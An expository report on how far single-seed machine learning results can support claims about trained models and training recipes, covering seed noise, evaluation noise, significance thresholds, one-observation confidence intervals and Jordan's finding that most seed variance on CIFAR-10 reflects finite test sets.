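# Single-seed development results in machine learning: what they can and cannot show before multi-seed evaluation

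## Random seeds, training runs and the claims made from them

Machine learning fits a program's behaviour to data instead of having a programmer write it out. Most current systems are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from initial weights and adjusts them step by step until the network does well on a set of examples. Nearly every training procedure makes random choices, which it draws from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but depends only on a starting number called the seed. Changing only the seed produces a different network and usually a different score.

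Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, already counted the random starting weights of a neural network among the sources of variation that a good statistical test must allow for. Even so, researchers often train each method once and compare the results. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, called single-run reporting common practice in computer vision and traced it to a time when computing power was scarce. One result is better than none, as Picard grants, and a team that repeated every experiment thirty times could try very few ideas. The practical question is therefore which claims a result from one, two or three seeds can support.

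### What a seed controls

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes four random choices that are common in neural network training. Before the first step, the program sets the weights to random values, for instance from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. It then shuffles the training data at random, which determines the examples in each small batch and the order of the batches. Augmentation randomly alters each training example, for instance by flipping or cropping a photograph, to add variety to a limited dataset. Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's internal units at each step, which limits how much the network can memorise its examples.

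One seed may drive all of these, or each may have its own. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) used separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation, so a network could be trained on the same augmented images in a different order. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) adapted existing language models to reason in Greek. Their seed set only the data order and the initial values of a small set of added weights, while the existing model started with the same weights in every run. A spread "across seeds" in one paper may therefore include sources of randomness that another paper held fixed.

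Reinforcement learning adds more sources of randomness. A program, called the agent, learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards, so it generates its own training data. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identified every random choice in deep Q-learning, an algorithm that learns to play Atari video games. The agent explores by taking a random action, with some probability, instead of the one it currently rates best. The environment can also be random. In one version of the Atari test bed, the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25, regardless of what the agent has just chosen. In another, each game opens with a random number of idle moves. Nagarajan and colleagues gave each of these sources its own seeded random number generator because of what they call a cascading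 effect. A small early difference changes which experiences the agent gathers, which changes what it learns and therefore what it experiences next.

Ordinary training is also sensitive to small changes, even without that feedback loop. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, slightly changing a single initial weight between two otherwise identical short runs changed about 7% of the predictions.

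### Repeatable runs and typical results

Fixing the seed means recording it and reusing it. The random number generator then produces the same sequence of numbers and, if nothing else differs, the run gives the same result. This helps with finding bugs and lets outsiders rerun a surprising experiment exactly to investigate it.

The literature has no settled terms for repeating an experiment. Nagarajan and colleagues call an exact repeat "replicability". Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, call it "methods reproducibility", and reserve "inferential reproducibility" for when a different experimental setup leads to the same conclusion. This report uses *repeatability* for getting the same numbers again by repeating the same run, and *replication* for reaching the same conclusion again from new runs.

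Fixing the random seed can make a training run repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold with other seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues repeatedly trained eight network designs on a standard set of handwritten digits, using different initial weights each time, and the ranking of the eight changed greatly from one trial to the next. A fixed seed could have made any one of those rankings repeatable.

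In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found that 24 used a single fixed seed, sometimes giving consistency or reproducibility as the reason. Bethard recommends tuning the seed like any other setting, by trying several and keeping the best. This makes sense for someone who needs one good model, but less sense for someone studying the training method, because, as Bethard also notes, there is no intuitive explanation of why one seed should do better than another.

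Even with every random choice held constant, two training runs can differ because of the hardware. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), on which most training runs, split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and for many operations the order in which the partial results are added is not fixed. The effect on one operation is tiny, 0.003% in a test that *Nondeterminism and Instability* reports, but training amplifies it. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs with every random choice held constant matched exactly on ordinary processors, but on GPUs their weights diverged within 100 steps.

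Setting a seed does not control this variation. A programmer can only switch off the operations that cause it, where the software allows, and accept slower training. *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the official documentation for the widely used training library PyTorch, warns that the same seed may give different results on a CPU and a GPU, and that PyTorch does not guarantee exact matches across software releases or platforms. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that even the random numbers can differ, because a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU turn the same seed into three different sequences. They trained a language model of about a billion weights so that anyone can replay any step bit for bit on common hardware. To do this, they had to fix the order of additions in every sum, make the data order independent of the number of machines, and replace the random number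 generator. These changes make a single run repeatable, but they do not show how results would vary with other seeds.

### Recipes, runs and an example

A *recipe* is everything that specifies a training procedure except the seed: the architecture (the network's layout), the data, the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each update). A *run* is one complete training of a recipe with one seed. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) use an analogy in which the recipe is a subspecies of rat and each run is one rat. A biologist who times one rat through a maze has learned about that rat, but she needs several to describe the subspecies, because individuals differ by birth and upbringing, much as agents differ in their initial weights and the data they encounter.

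A *development run* is a run whose result could still change the recipe, the measure or the hypothesis. A researcher who tries a setting, looks at the score and adjusts the setting is making development runs. *Fresh seeds* are seeds whose results did not influence any of those choices. A recipe that won partly by luck tends to score better on the seeds used to choose it than on fresh seeds.

In an invented example, a researcher designs two small networks, A and B, that sort short texts into categories and differ only in architecture. During development, she trains each network once and tests both on the same 1,000 texts, which neither saw in training. Network A gets 760 right (76%) and network B gets 700 right (70%).

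### What a score can be about

Dietterich sorted the statistical questions of machine learning into nine kinds. Within a single field of application, the main division is between questions about trained classifiers and questions about the algorithms that produce them. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells will build one trained classifier into it, and wants that classifier to be accurate. A company that sells an e-mail program which keeps learning each user's idea of junk mail needs an algorithm that usually does well, because the algorithm will train repeatedly on data nobody has seen yet. With results from a few seeds, it helps to distinguish four targets.

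The narrowest claim is about *this trained model*, meaning network A with its current weights, and how well it will do on further texts. The uncertainty comes from the test, since another 1,000 texts would give a slightly different score. In some fields, scores vary even when the same model repeats the same task. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a low-cost robot arm, found that one saved model scored differently when it was tested again. The spread in a fixed model's scores is called *evaluation noise*, while *seed noise* is the spread between runs of one recipe that differ only in the seed.

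An *existence claim* says that a recipe can produce some outcome at least once. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) observes critically that a paper reporting only its best model in effect claims "There once existed an instance of our model" that reached a certain score. But sometimes the question is whether an outcome is possible at all. Patterson and colleagues, for example, cite TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program, as a demonstration of what reinforcement learning made possible.

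A *typicality claim* is about what a training recipe usually does, so it concerns the whole range of results the recipe would give over all seeds. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) formalises this by treating an algorithm's performance as a random variable and each run as one realisation of it, like one throw of a die.

The last type of claim, a *comparison claim*, is that one recipe beats another. This can mean that it scores higher on average or that it scores higher in most runs, and one can be true without the other. Suppose one recipe scores 80% in nine runs out of ten and 10% in the tenth, while its rival always scores 75%. The first recipe scores higher in most runs, but its average is only 73%.

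It is easy to slip from a claim about one trained model to a claim about the approach that produced it. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, give the example of a paper that took the winning model of a 2013 image-recognition contest as proof of the "year's best approach". They object that each approach can produce many models, and one model from approach A may beat one from approach B while losing to most of B's others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that they had made the same mistake. They had based every claim about two recipes on a single score for each, which assumes that training the same recipe twice would give the same score. When they changed only the seed, the score moved by more than any of the differences they had spent weeks interpreting.

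### A few statistical terms

Before calculating anything, a researcher has to decide what counts as one data point. For a claim about a recipe, it is one run. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns students against treating a million measurements from a single simulation as a million independent experiments. It would be the same mistake to treat the 1,000 test texts as 1,000 observations of recipe A, because they provide a lot of information about network A but only one observation of the recipe.

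Say that five runs of some other recipe score 81, 84, 79, 85 and 86%. The *mean* is their sum divided by five, 83%. The *standard deviation* describes how far single runs typically fall from the mean. To get it, take each run's distance from the mean, square the distances, add them up, divide by the number of runs minus one, and take the square root:

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

The sample standard deviation of these runs is √(34/4), or about 2.9 points, and this is the usual way to state seed noise. With a single run the formula gives zero divided by zero, so one run provides no estimate of seed noise.

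The *standard error* is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 2.9/√5, or about 1.3 points. It describes the precision of the mean, not the spread of the runs. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error, while the standard deviation would settle towards its true value. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated from the standard error. With five runs and roughly bell-shaped results, it extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, from 79.4% to 86.6%. If many researchers repeated the exercise with new seeds, about 95% of their intervals would contain the recipe's true mean.

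Researchers often compare two recipes with a significance test, which calculates the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the recipes were equally good. By convention, they report a difference when that probability is below 5%. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a difference of a stated size when the difference is real. It rises with the number of runs and the size of the difference, and falls as seed noise grows. Many studies aim for 80% power. When power is low, failing to detect a difference is only weak evidence that there is none, because the test would probably have missed a real one.

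### What a reader might conclude from 76 and 70

Colleagues who see the researcher's two scores could come away believing quite different things:

- Network A, as it now stands, will classify new texts of this kind more accurately than network B.
- Network A will be right on about 76% of them.
- Recipe A can reach 76%.
- Recipe B cannot reach 76%.
- Recipe A usually scores somewhere near 76%.
- Recipe A beats recipe B, on average or in most runs.
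- The advantage is about six points.
- The difference in architecture is what causes it.
- Recipe A would also win on other texts, or with larger networks.
- The researcher should carry on with A and drop B.

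## What one run can establish

Of the claims on that list, "Recipe A can reach 76%" needs the least evidence, because it is an existence claim and one occurrence proves it. Even if the next fifty runs all score 60%, recipe A will still have reached 76% once. The same run also refutes the claim that a network of this design never gets past 70% on these texts.

But a single run shows what a recipe can do only if the score comes from the recipe, and not from a bug, test texts that slipped into the training data, or a careless scoring script. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes scripts that scored models too high or too low. One accepted the last number in a language model's output as its answer, and so gave credit for numbers that were never meant as answers. Another cut a model off before it had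 finished reasoning, which made a working model look broken. With a longer limit and stricter answer extraction, the same model scored 90.5%. Extra seeds would not have exposed either fault, because every run would have gone through the same script.

An existence claim that includes a number is also subject to evaluation noise. Network A certainly got 760 of these 1,000 texts right, but its accuracy on texts of this kind in general has a standard error of √(0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000), about 1.35 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 73% to 79%. Smaller tests are much noisier. Verma had a model that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on a set of 500. With 36 questions, the 95% interval around a score near 50% extends 16 points each way.

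The claim that recipe B cannot reach 76% needs far more evidence than the claim about A. It would be true only if every run of B fell short, and the researcher has seen only one run of B.

### From "can" to "usually"

One run shows little about typical behaviour, which is easier to see if we count a run as a success when it reaches 75% and ignore its exact score. The prevalence *p* is the share of all possible runs of recipe A that would succeed. The researcher has one run, and it succeeded.

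After one success in one run, the exact two-sided 95% interval for the prevalence *p* is 2.5% to 100%. The interval excludes a value of *p* only if that value gives less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the one observed, or of one at least as low. The probability of one success in one run is *p*, so the lower limit is 2.5%. The upper limit is 100% because a recipe that always succeeds would certainly have succeeded here. After one failure, the interval would be 0% to 97.5%.

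A pattern that appears in only one run out of thirty could still turn up in the first run. Seeing the pattern in a single run is forty times as probable if it always occurs as it is if it occurs in 2.5% of runs, which is fair evidence that the pattern is not very rare. But seeing it is only twice as probable if it always occurs as it is if it occurs in half of runs, and that is usually the distinction a reader cares about. Narrowing the range of plausible prevalences takes several runs.

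If recipe A scores 76% in one run, and the researcher did not pick that run out of several, 76% is a fair estimate of the recipe's mean score and the best one available from that run alone. But a single run doesn't show how far the next score might be from 76%, so it can't establish that recipe A usually scores near 76%.

### The gap between two single runs

If methods A and B were equally good and each were run once, A would still score higher about half the time, so which one scores higher is almost worthless as evidence of which is better. The size of the gap can be informative, but only if we know how large a gap different seeds alone would produce.

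Suppose the researcher knows the seed noise σ from elsewhere. Suppose also that σ is the same for both recipes, that the runs are independent and that scores are roughly bell-shaped. Each score is then its recipe's mean plus a random error with variance σ² (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). When one independent quantity is subtracted from another, their variances add, because the errors are as likely to pull apart as to cancel. The gap therefore has variance 2σ² and standard deviation √2·σ. If the two recipes have equal means, gaps centre on zero, and 5% of them lie more than 1.96 standard deviations away on one side or the other. The gap reaches the conventional level of significance when

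|score A − score B| > 1.96 · √2 · σ ≈ 2.8σ

If scores have a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2σ, and people often forget the √2. Single runs of two equally good recipes differ by more than σ almost half the time, and by more than 2σ about 16% of the time. *Adjustment-Anchor Dependence in Formulaic Alpha Languages* (2026), which studies programs that search for formulas to predict share returns, measured nearly the same factor. In one set of ten-seed comparisons, the score had a standard deviation of 0.0220 across seeds, while the difference between two seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0309, or 1.40 times as much. The paper uses the larger figure to judge whether a defect in the data changed the score by more than a new seed would.

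The researcher can't tell from the scores of 76 and 70 alone whether σ is small or large, and the conclusion depends on it. If σ is 0.15 points, meaning that retraining typically moves the score by one or two texts in a thousand, the threshold is 0.42 points and the six-point gap is fourteen times as large. Recipe A is then better on these texts, by close to six points. If σ is 4.4 points, the threshold is 12.2 points. Two equally good recipes would then produce a gap of six or more about one time in three, and the 95% interval for the true difference runs from −6 to +18 points.

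A recipe whose true advantage equals the 2.8σ threshold will show a significant gap in only half of single-run comparisons, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. For 80% power with one run per recipe, the true advantage has to be about 4σ.

The threshold allows for seed noise only. A claim about *other* texts of the same kind must also allow for sampling error in the test set. If the two networks make unrelated errors, sampling gives the gap a standard error of about two points, and with σ = 0.15 the threshold rises from 0.42 to nearly four. The six-point gap still passes, but a two-point gap would not, although it is well above the threshold for seed noise alone. To check its method for auditing whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, *CleanScore* (2026) deliberately trained four models on leaked questions, four times each, changing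 only the seed. Its interval first resamples the questions and then adds a separate seed component, calculated from the spread of each model's four runs, which would have been impossible with one run per model.

Claims that two recipes are *equally* good are no safer. Verma reported, from one seed, that compressing a model's weights to a 4-bit format called NF4 did not reduce quality compared with the usual 16-bit format, BF16. Verma retracted the claim after working out how many seeds it would take to support it. According to the handbook, seed noise in its reinforcement-learning runs is about five points. With that much noise, two recipes that score the same in one run each could still differ by almost 14 points in either direction.

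### Borrowing the noise from another recipe

Everything above depends on a σ that the researcher did not measure. In practice, the estimate comes from repeated runs in an earlier paper, of a smaller model or of a similar recipe. How much an error in it matters depends on how far the estimate is below the largest σ at which the gap would still be significant. For a six-point gap, that limit is 6/2.8, or about 2.1 points. If the estimate is 0.15 points, the true σ could be fourteen times larger and the gap would still be significant. If the estimate is 2 points, even a small underestimate could change the conclusion.

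An estimate of σ taken from a closely related recipe can be wrong by a factor of three. In Verma's measurements, the NF4 runs had about a third of the seed noise of the BF16 runs, so the same claim needed about seven seeds in NF4 and 56 in BF16. The only stated difference between the two was the number of bits used to store each weight. If a researcher measures σ on the less noisy recipe and applies it to a pair of the noisier kind, the significance threshold will be a third of what it should be, and two equally good recipes will appear to differ significantly in about half of all comparisons instead of one in twenty. If σ is underestimated by a factor of two, the false alarm rate is a third.

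The temptation to borrow an estimate of seed variation from other experiments is strongest when runs take a lot of compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined the standard scores for sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a language model's internal activity into parts people might be able to interpret. The study trained each variant on one panel of closely related variants with three seeds. On nine of its measures, a different variant ranked first with each seed. The study used only one seed on a second panel, which compared different architectures and trained them five times as long, because repeats would have taken too much compute. Its justification is that the variants on the second panel differ much more from each other, so one seed is broadly enough.

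That argument rests on the size of the margin, and it is reasonable for the largest gaps. It assumes that seed noise did not grow along with the differences when the architectures changed and the training lengthened. Only repeated runs on the second panel could check this, and the study lists such a repeat as useful future work.

A σ estimated from three runs is also imprecise even for the recipe it came from. If scores are normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from half the estimate to six times as much. The 1.96 in the threshold is correct only when σ is known almost exactly. If σ comes from five runs, the multiplier is 2.78 and the gap must exceed 3.9 times the estimate. If it comes from three, the multiplier is 4.30 and the gap must exceed 6.1 times the estimate. Few single-run comparisons that cite someone else's seed noise include this correction.

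Borrowing the standard deviation across seeds, σ, from an older recipe is most defensible when the task, test set and measure are the same and the new recipe differs little from the old one. But the new recipe may still fail in a way the old one didn't. If it collapses on one seed in ten, its scores don't follow a bell curve, and rescaling the old σ won't describe them.

### A confidence interval from a single score

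A single run cannot be used to estimate σ, because its score is consistent with any amount of noise. A score of 76 could come from a recipe with a mean of 76 and no noise, from one with a mean of 70 that landed six points high, or from one with a mean of 50 and very large noise. The usual way to choose between such explanations is maximum likelihood, which favors whichever makes the data most probable. With only one run, that is always the explanation with no noise, so using this method would mean concluding that seeds make no difference, whatever the score.

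A single observation from a bell-shaped distribution is enough to construct a valid confidence interval for the mean, even when the spread is unknown. *Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters* (Gerard, 2026) traces the first published version to Abbott and Rosenblatt in 1962. Wall, Boen and Tweedie presented it again in *The American Statistician* in 2001, for samples of size one and two. If this interval were usable, single-run papers could report error bars.

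To construct it, choose a reference value *a* before seeing the data. Then observe the score X and take

X ± c · |X − a|

Rodríguez gives a short derivation in *Confidence Intervals From One Observation*. The interval misses the true mean μ only if X lands more than *c* times closer to *a* than to μ. When the noise is small compared with the distance between *a* and μ, X stays near μ and rarely gets that close to *a*. When the noise is large, X varies so widely that it rarely lands in the small zone around *a*. A miss is most likely when the noise is about equal to the distance, and its probability then depends only on *c*. Setting *c* to 5 gives at least 90% coverage. For 95%, *c* has to be 9.68, the value at which the coverage formula in Portnoy and DasGupta's *Valid confidence intervals for μ,σ when there is only one observation available* (2022) has a minimum of 95.0%.

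With the natural choice *a* = 0, network A's score gives a 95% interval for the recipe's mean accuracy of 76 ± 736, or from −660% to 812%. Accuracy always lies between 0 and 100%, so the researcher has learned nothing. With *a* = 50, the interval shrinks to between −176% and 328%. With *a* = 75, it becomes 66% to 86%, which looks respectable, and with *a* = 76 it has no width at all. The score is the same each time, so the apparent precision comes entirely from how close the researcher's guess is to it. Rodríguez likewise concludes that the best *a* is one's best prior guess at the mean.

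The method can be credible when *a* is a real forecast made before the observation. Gerard applies a slightly different form, centred midway between X and *a*, to the speeds of objects that enter the solar system from interstellar space. A prediction published eight months before astronomers discovered the first such object put their mean speed at 25 km/s. The object moved at 26.4 km/s, which gives an interval of 12.2 to 39.2 km/s for the mean. Someone trying out a new network seldom has such an independent forecast, and the guarantee no longer holds if they choose *a* after seeing the score.

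The interval has a more basic problem when used for comparisons. If the single observation is the six-point gap and the reference value is zero, meaning no difference, the interval is 6 ± 58. Because *c* is greater than one, the interval always contains its reference value, so with a reference value of zero, no gap of any size could be evidence of a difference. To exclude zero here, the researcher would have had to choose a reference value between 5.4 and 6.6 points before training either network.

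Rodríguez shows that one run also gives an interval for the noise itself. The range from 0 to 17 times |X| contains σ at least 95% of the time. For a score of 76, that puts the upper limit on recipe A's seed noise at 1,292 percentage points. One run therefore provides some information about its own seed noise, but too little to act on. Portnoy and DasGupta, who extend these results, call the ones for a single ordinary measurement "mainly an intriguing curiosity".

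### Steadiness within a run

A single run may produce only one score, but it contains thousands of measurements. In the chapter "Single Seeds, Honestly", Verma argues that these can stand in for the missing runs, having discussed in an earlier chapter how many seeds small gains require. The example is EAGLE-3, a method for speeding up text generation in which a small trained model drafts several tokens (words or pieces of words) ahead and the large model checks them together. The acceptance length is the number of drafted tokens that the large model accepts. Verma reported it from one seed and defended doing so as follows.

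1. The acceptance length varied little from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so its average over many prompts is precise.
2. It also varied little, by 1.6 percentage points, across different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. The result therefore does not depend on one lucky setting.
3. If a result is this steady inside one trial, the variation between seeds must be small too.
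4. The single-seed figure is therefore good to within about ±2 points, the larger of two bounds: the uncertainty from the choice of prompts and the spread across temperatures.

The first two steps are sound. The third carries the argument, and it does not follow from them. Write the score of one run on one prompt as a sum of three parts: the recipe's mean, an offset that belongs to the run, and a deviation that belongs to the prompt. The offset is whatever this seed's initial weights and data order did to the finished model, and it shifts the results on all prompts together. Averaged over *m* prompts, a run's score has the variance

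σ²(run) + σ²(prompt) / m

A larger test set shrinks the error from sampling prompts towards zero but does not change the offset due to the training seed. Comparing prompts within one run cannot measure that offset, because it is common to every prompt and cancels out. Changing the temperature cannot measure it either, because the same trained model, with the same offset, answers at every temperature.

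In a hypothetical example, one run has an average acceptance length of 3.0 tokens over 1,000 prompts, and another run of the same recipe averages 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.082. Each average has a standard error of less than 0.003, so either run alone would look very steady, even though the two differ by half a token. The same problem occurs in practice with FID, a score for the realism of generated images, which can change very little when one trained generator is scored again but still shift when the generator is retrained.

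Each of the text classifiers' answers is either right or wrong, so the standard deviation across texts depends only on the score. At 76% correct, it is √(0.76 × 0.24), or 43 points, for any recipe. The standard error of 1.35 points is therefore the same whether recipe A's seed noise is 0.15 points or 4.4 points, and the researcher can't use it to determine which is true.

Verma's earlier chapter agrees with this. It lists several standard deviations that people confuse and allows only the spread across independent runs to support a statement about seeds. Spread across prompts is useful for the confidence interval of one evaluation, it notes, but not for seed counts. The later chapter's own verdicts fit that rule better than they fit step 3:

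| Claim from one seed | Defensible? | Verma's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance length, averaged over many prompts | Yes, after resampling the prompts to estimate the uncertainty | The many prompts bound the average |
| A speed-up in running time | Yes, with repeated batches | The measurement error is bounded |
| A two-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning | No | Variation between seeds dominates |
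| "This method is stable across runs" | No | Stability is the very thing that depends on the seed |

The two claims that pass can be read as claims about one finished system, either how well this draft model works with this large model or how fast this software runs on this machine. The relevant uncertainty is then evaluation noise, which can be bounded by using many prompts or repeated batches. The two claims that fail are about what a training recipe does. On this reading, the EAGLE-3 figure is well supported for the draft model Verma tested, but not as a prediction that anyone who trains a draft model with the same recipe will score within two points of it.

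The researcher with two classifiers can already compare the trained networks themselves. Network A beat network B by six points on 1,000 texts, with a standard error of about two points, so A, as trained, is very probably more accurate than B on new texts of this kind.

Step 3 could still hold as an empirical regularity. Perhaps draft models that are steady across prompts also tend to come out alike when retrained. To find out, someone would have to train many draft models with different seeds and compare the spread across prompts with the spread across seeds. A later single-seed result could then cite that finding and use the σ estimated from those runs.

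## How far results move between runs of the same recipe

The two values of seed noise tried on networks A and B, 0.15 and 4.4 points, come from real experiments. The smaller is from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, for which Keller Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times. The larger is the spread of three runs of the language model that Kirouane and Petrocheilos adapted to Greek, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Some of this thirtyfold difference comes from the training, because some recipes produce more consistent quality than others. Test size also contributes. The classifier was tested on 10,000 images and the language model on 1,000 questions, and equally good models tend to differ more in score on a smaller test.

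### New seeds, new test items and new data splits

If the researcher retrains network A with a new seed and tests it on the same 1,000 texts, the score might drop from 76 to 74. This seed noise could mean that the new network is worse at texts of this kind. It could also mean that the network is just as good but makes its mistakes on different texts, and these 1,000 happen to include a few more of the texts it gets wrong.

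Evaluation noise involves no retraining. A new train-test split changes both the training data and the test data.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the noise in language-model scores into prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Their variances add up to the total variance. Wang counts the training seed as a source of prediction noise, and points out that trying new seeds on a fixed test cannot measure data noise. Suppose two models each give the same answers every time they take a test of 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would always show the same two-point lead. But a new set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about five points, so the lead is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

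An experiment has to vary the sources of spread separately to measure how much each contributes. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), for instance, tests agents from 30 seeds on the same set of maps and repeats the tests, so it can estimate how much of the spread comes from the seeds, the maps, the pairing of seed and map, and differences between repeats of the same test.

### Reseeding one source at a time

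In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied sources of randomness in training one at a time on five tasks, changing the seed for each source 200 times and holding everything else fixed. The tasks were classifying small photographs, outlining objects in larger ones, judging the sentiment of sentences, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. The sources included initial weights, data order, augmentation, dropout and the data sample. The researchers varied the data sample by bootstrapping, which means drawing a training set at random from the available examples, allowing repeats, and testing on the examples not drawn.

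Resampling the data moved the scores most. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the data order. Repeating the hyperparameter search caused, on average, about as much variance as changing the initial weights. On the three classification tasks tested, the spread from resampling was close to √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error of a score *p* on *n* test items. Most of that spread therefore reflects the limited size of the test sets.

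A researcher who varies only the initial weights misses the largest source, and adding more runs doesn't fix this. All the runs share one training set, one test set and one choice of hyperparameters. If that test set happens to be a point easier than usual, every run scores about a point too high, and so does their average. Bouthillier and colleagues express this with the usual formula for an average of *k* correlated results, where σ² is the variance of one run and ρ the correlation that the shared choices create:

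variance of the average = σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρσ²

The first term shrinks as *k* grows, but the second approaches ρσ². If ρ is 0.5, the average of a hundred runs has a variance of 0.505σ², slightly more than the 0.5σ² for the average of two independent runs.

The measurements were close to this example. When only the initial weights varied, averaging any number of runs was no more precise than averaging two independent runs, each with its own data split and hyperparameter search. When the data split varied instead, the average was as precise as one over two to ten independent runs, depending on the task. When everything except the hyperparameter search varied, it was as precise as one over two to a hundred independent runs. A hundred runs of this last kind took 21 hours, while a hundred independent runs took 1,070 hours.

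The shared error fully affects an estimate of how well recipe A classifies new texts. When two recipes are compared on the same test set, part of the error cancels, because a set that is easy for both raises both scores. The comparison can still be off if the test set or the training examples happen to suit one recipe better than the other.

### Lucky seeds on new test data

In 2021 Picard trained the same small network 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. Scores ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a difference that many computer vision researchers would have considered a publishable improvement. Most runs were much closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and 10,000 draws from a bell curve with that spread would also cover about 1.8 points. Training for twice as long only reduced the standard deviation to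 0.20. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, Picard started from pretrained networks and tried 50 seeds per network, and the best and worst were about half a point apart. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

If that were right, a seed that does well on one set of images should also do well on another. Jordan tested this with a similar network on the same photographs, with 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths. Training length is counted in epochs, or passes through the training data.

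| Epochs | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs the average score was 94.42%, but some seeds passed 95%, with over 10% fewer errors than average. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves and scored every network on both. After short training, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, but after 64 epochs this correlation had almost disappeared. Judging by the spread of scores, the best quarter of networks on the first half probably beat the average there by roughly a quarter of a point. On the second half they beat it by 0.02 points, and the single best network on the first half did no better than average on the second.

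This happens because a network's mistakes on different test images are almost independent. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified one particular test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, about 22.0% of the networks (0.362 × 0.607) would get both right, and 21.8% did. Among the nearly 50 million possible pairs of test images, there were only five for which the share of networks getting both right differed from this kind of prediction by more than two percentage points.

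Each test image therefore behaves like a coin with its own bias, flipped again in every run, so the number of correct answers out of 10,000 varies even if the biases stay the same. Jordan calculated that the observed biases would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149, so nearly all of the seed noise came from testing on a finite set of images. The small excess comes from real differences between networks. After a minor correction for sample size, it implies a standard deviation of 0.033 points in accuracy on the underlying distribution, meaning the unlimited supply of similar images from which the test set came.

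These runs also make it harder to assign shares of the variance to different sources. After four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.45 points when initial weights, data order and augmentation all varied, and 0.38 when only the initial weights did. After 64 epochs there was no detectable difference (0.160 and 0.158 points), and varying any one of the three was enough to produce the full spread. After 128 epochs, even the slight change to a single initial weight mentioned earlier changed 5.14% of predictions, almost as many as the 5.19% that differed between runs with completely different seeds.

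### Predicting seed noise from the error rate

For tasks with two categories, Jordan proved a formula that predicts this artefact without repeated runs. The formula depends on a property called class-wise calibration, which Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 to hold approximately for neural networks. Under this property, if 30% of runs label each text in a group "positive", about 30% of those texts really are positive.

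1. For a given text, call the share of runs that label it positive *q*. By calibration, a share *q* of such texts really are positive.
2. A run can label a negative text positive, with probability q(1 − q), or a positive text negative, also with probability q(1 − q). The error rate, err, is therefore the average of 2q(1 − q) over all texts.
3. On any one text, a run is either right or wrong, and this outcome varies between runs with variance q(1 − q), whichever label is correct. That is half the expression in step 2, so the average variance per text is err/2.
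4. If errors on different texts are independent, averaging over *n* texts divides this variance by *n*.

variance across seeds ≈ err / (2n)

The exact theorem adds the variance of true accuracy between networks, which is negligible in the 64-epoch runs. To check the formula, Jordan combined the ten image classes into two groups in all 511 possible ways. The formula's predictions accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the measured spread. With more than two classes, the proof gives only a minimum, which is err divided by the product of *n* and the number of classes.

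Suppose the researcher's texts fall into two categories. Network A gets 24% of 1,000 texts wrong, so the formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.24/2,000), or 1.1 points. For network B, with 30% wrong, it gives 1.2 points. The gap between them then has a standard deviation of 1.6 points and would be significant at about 3.2 points or more. The observed gap of 6 points is above that threshold, and the researcher can establish this without any extra runs.

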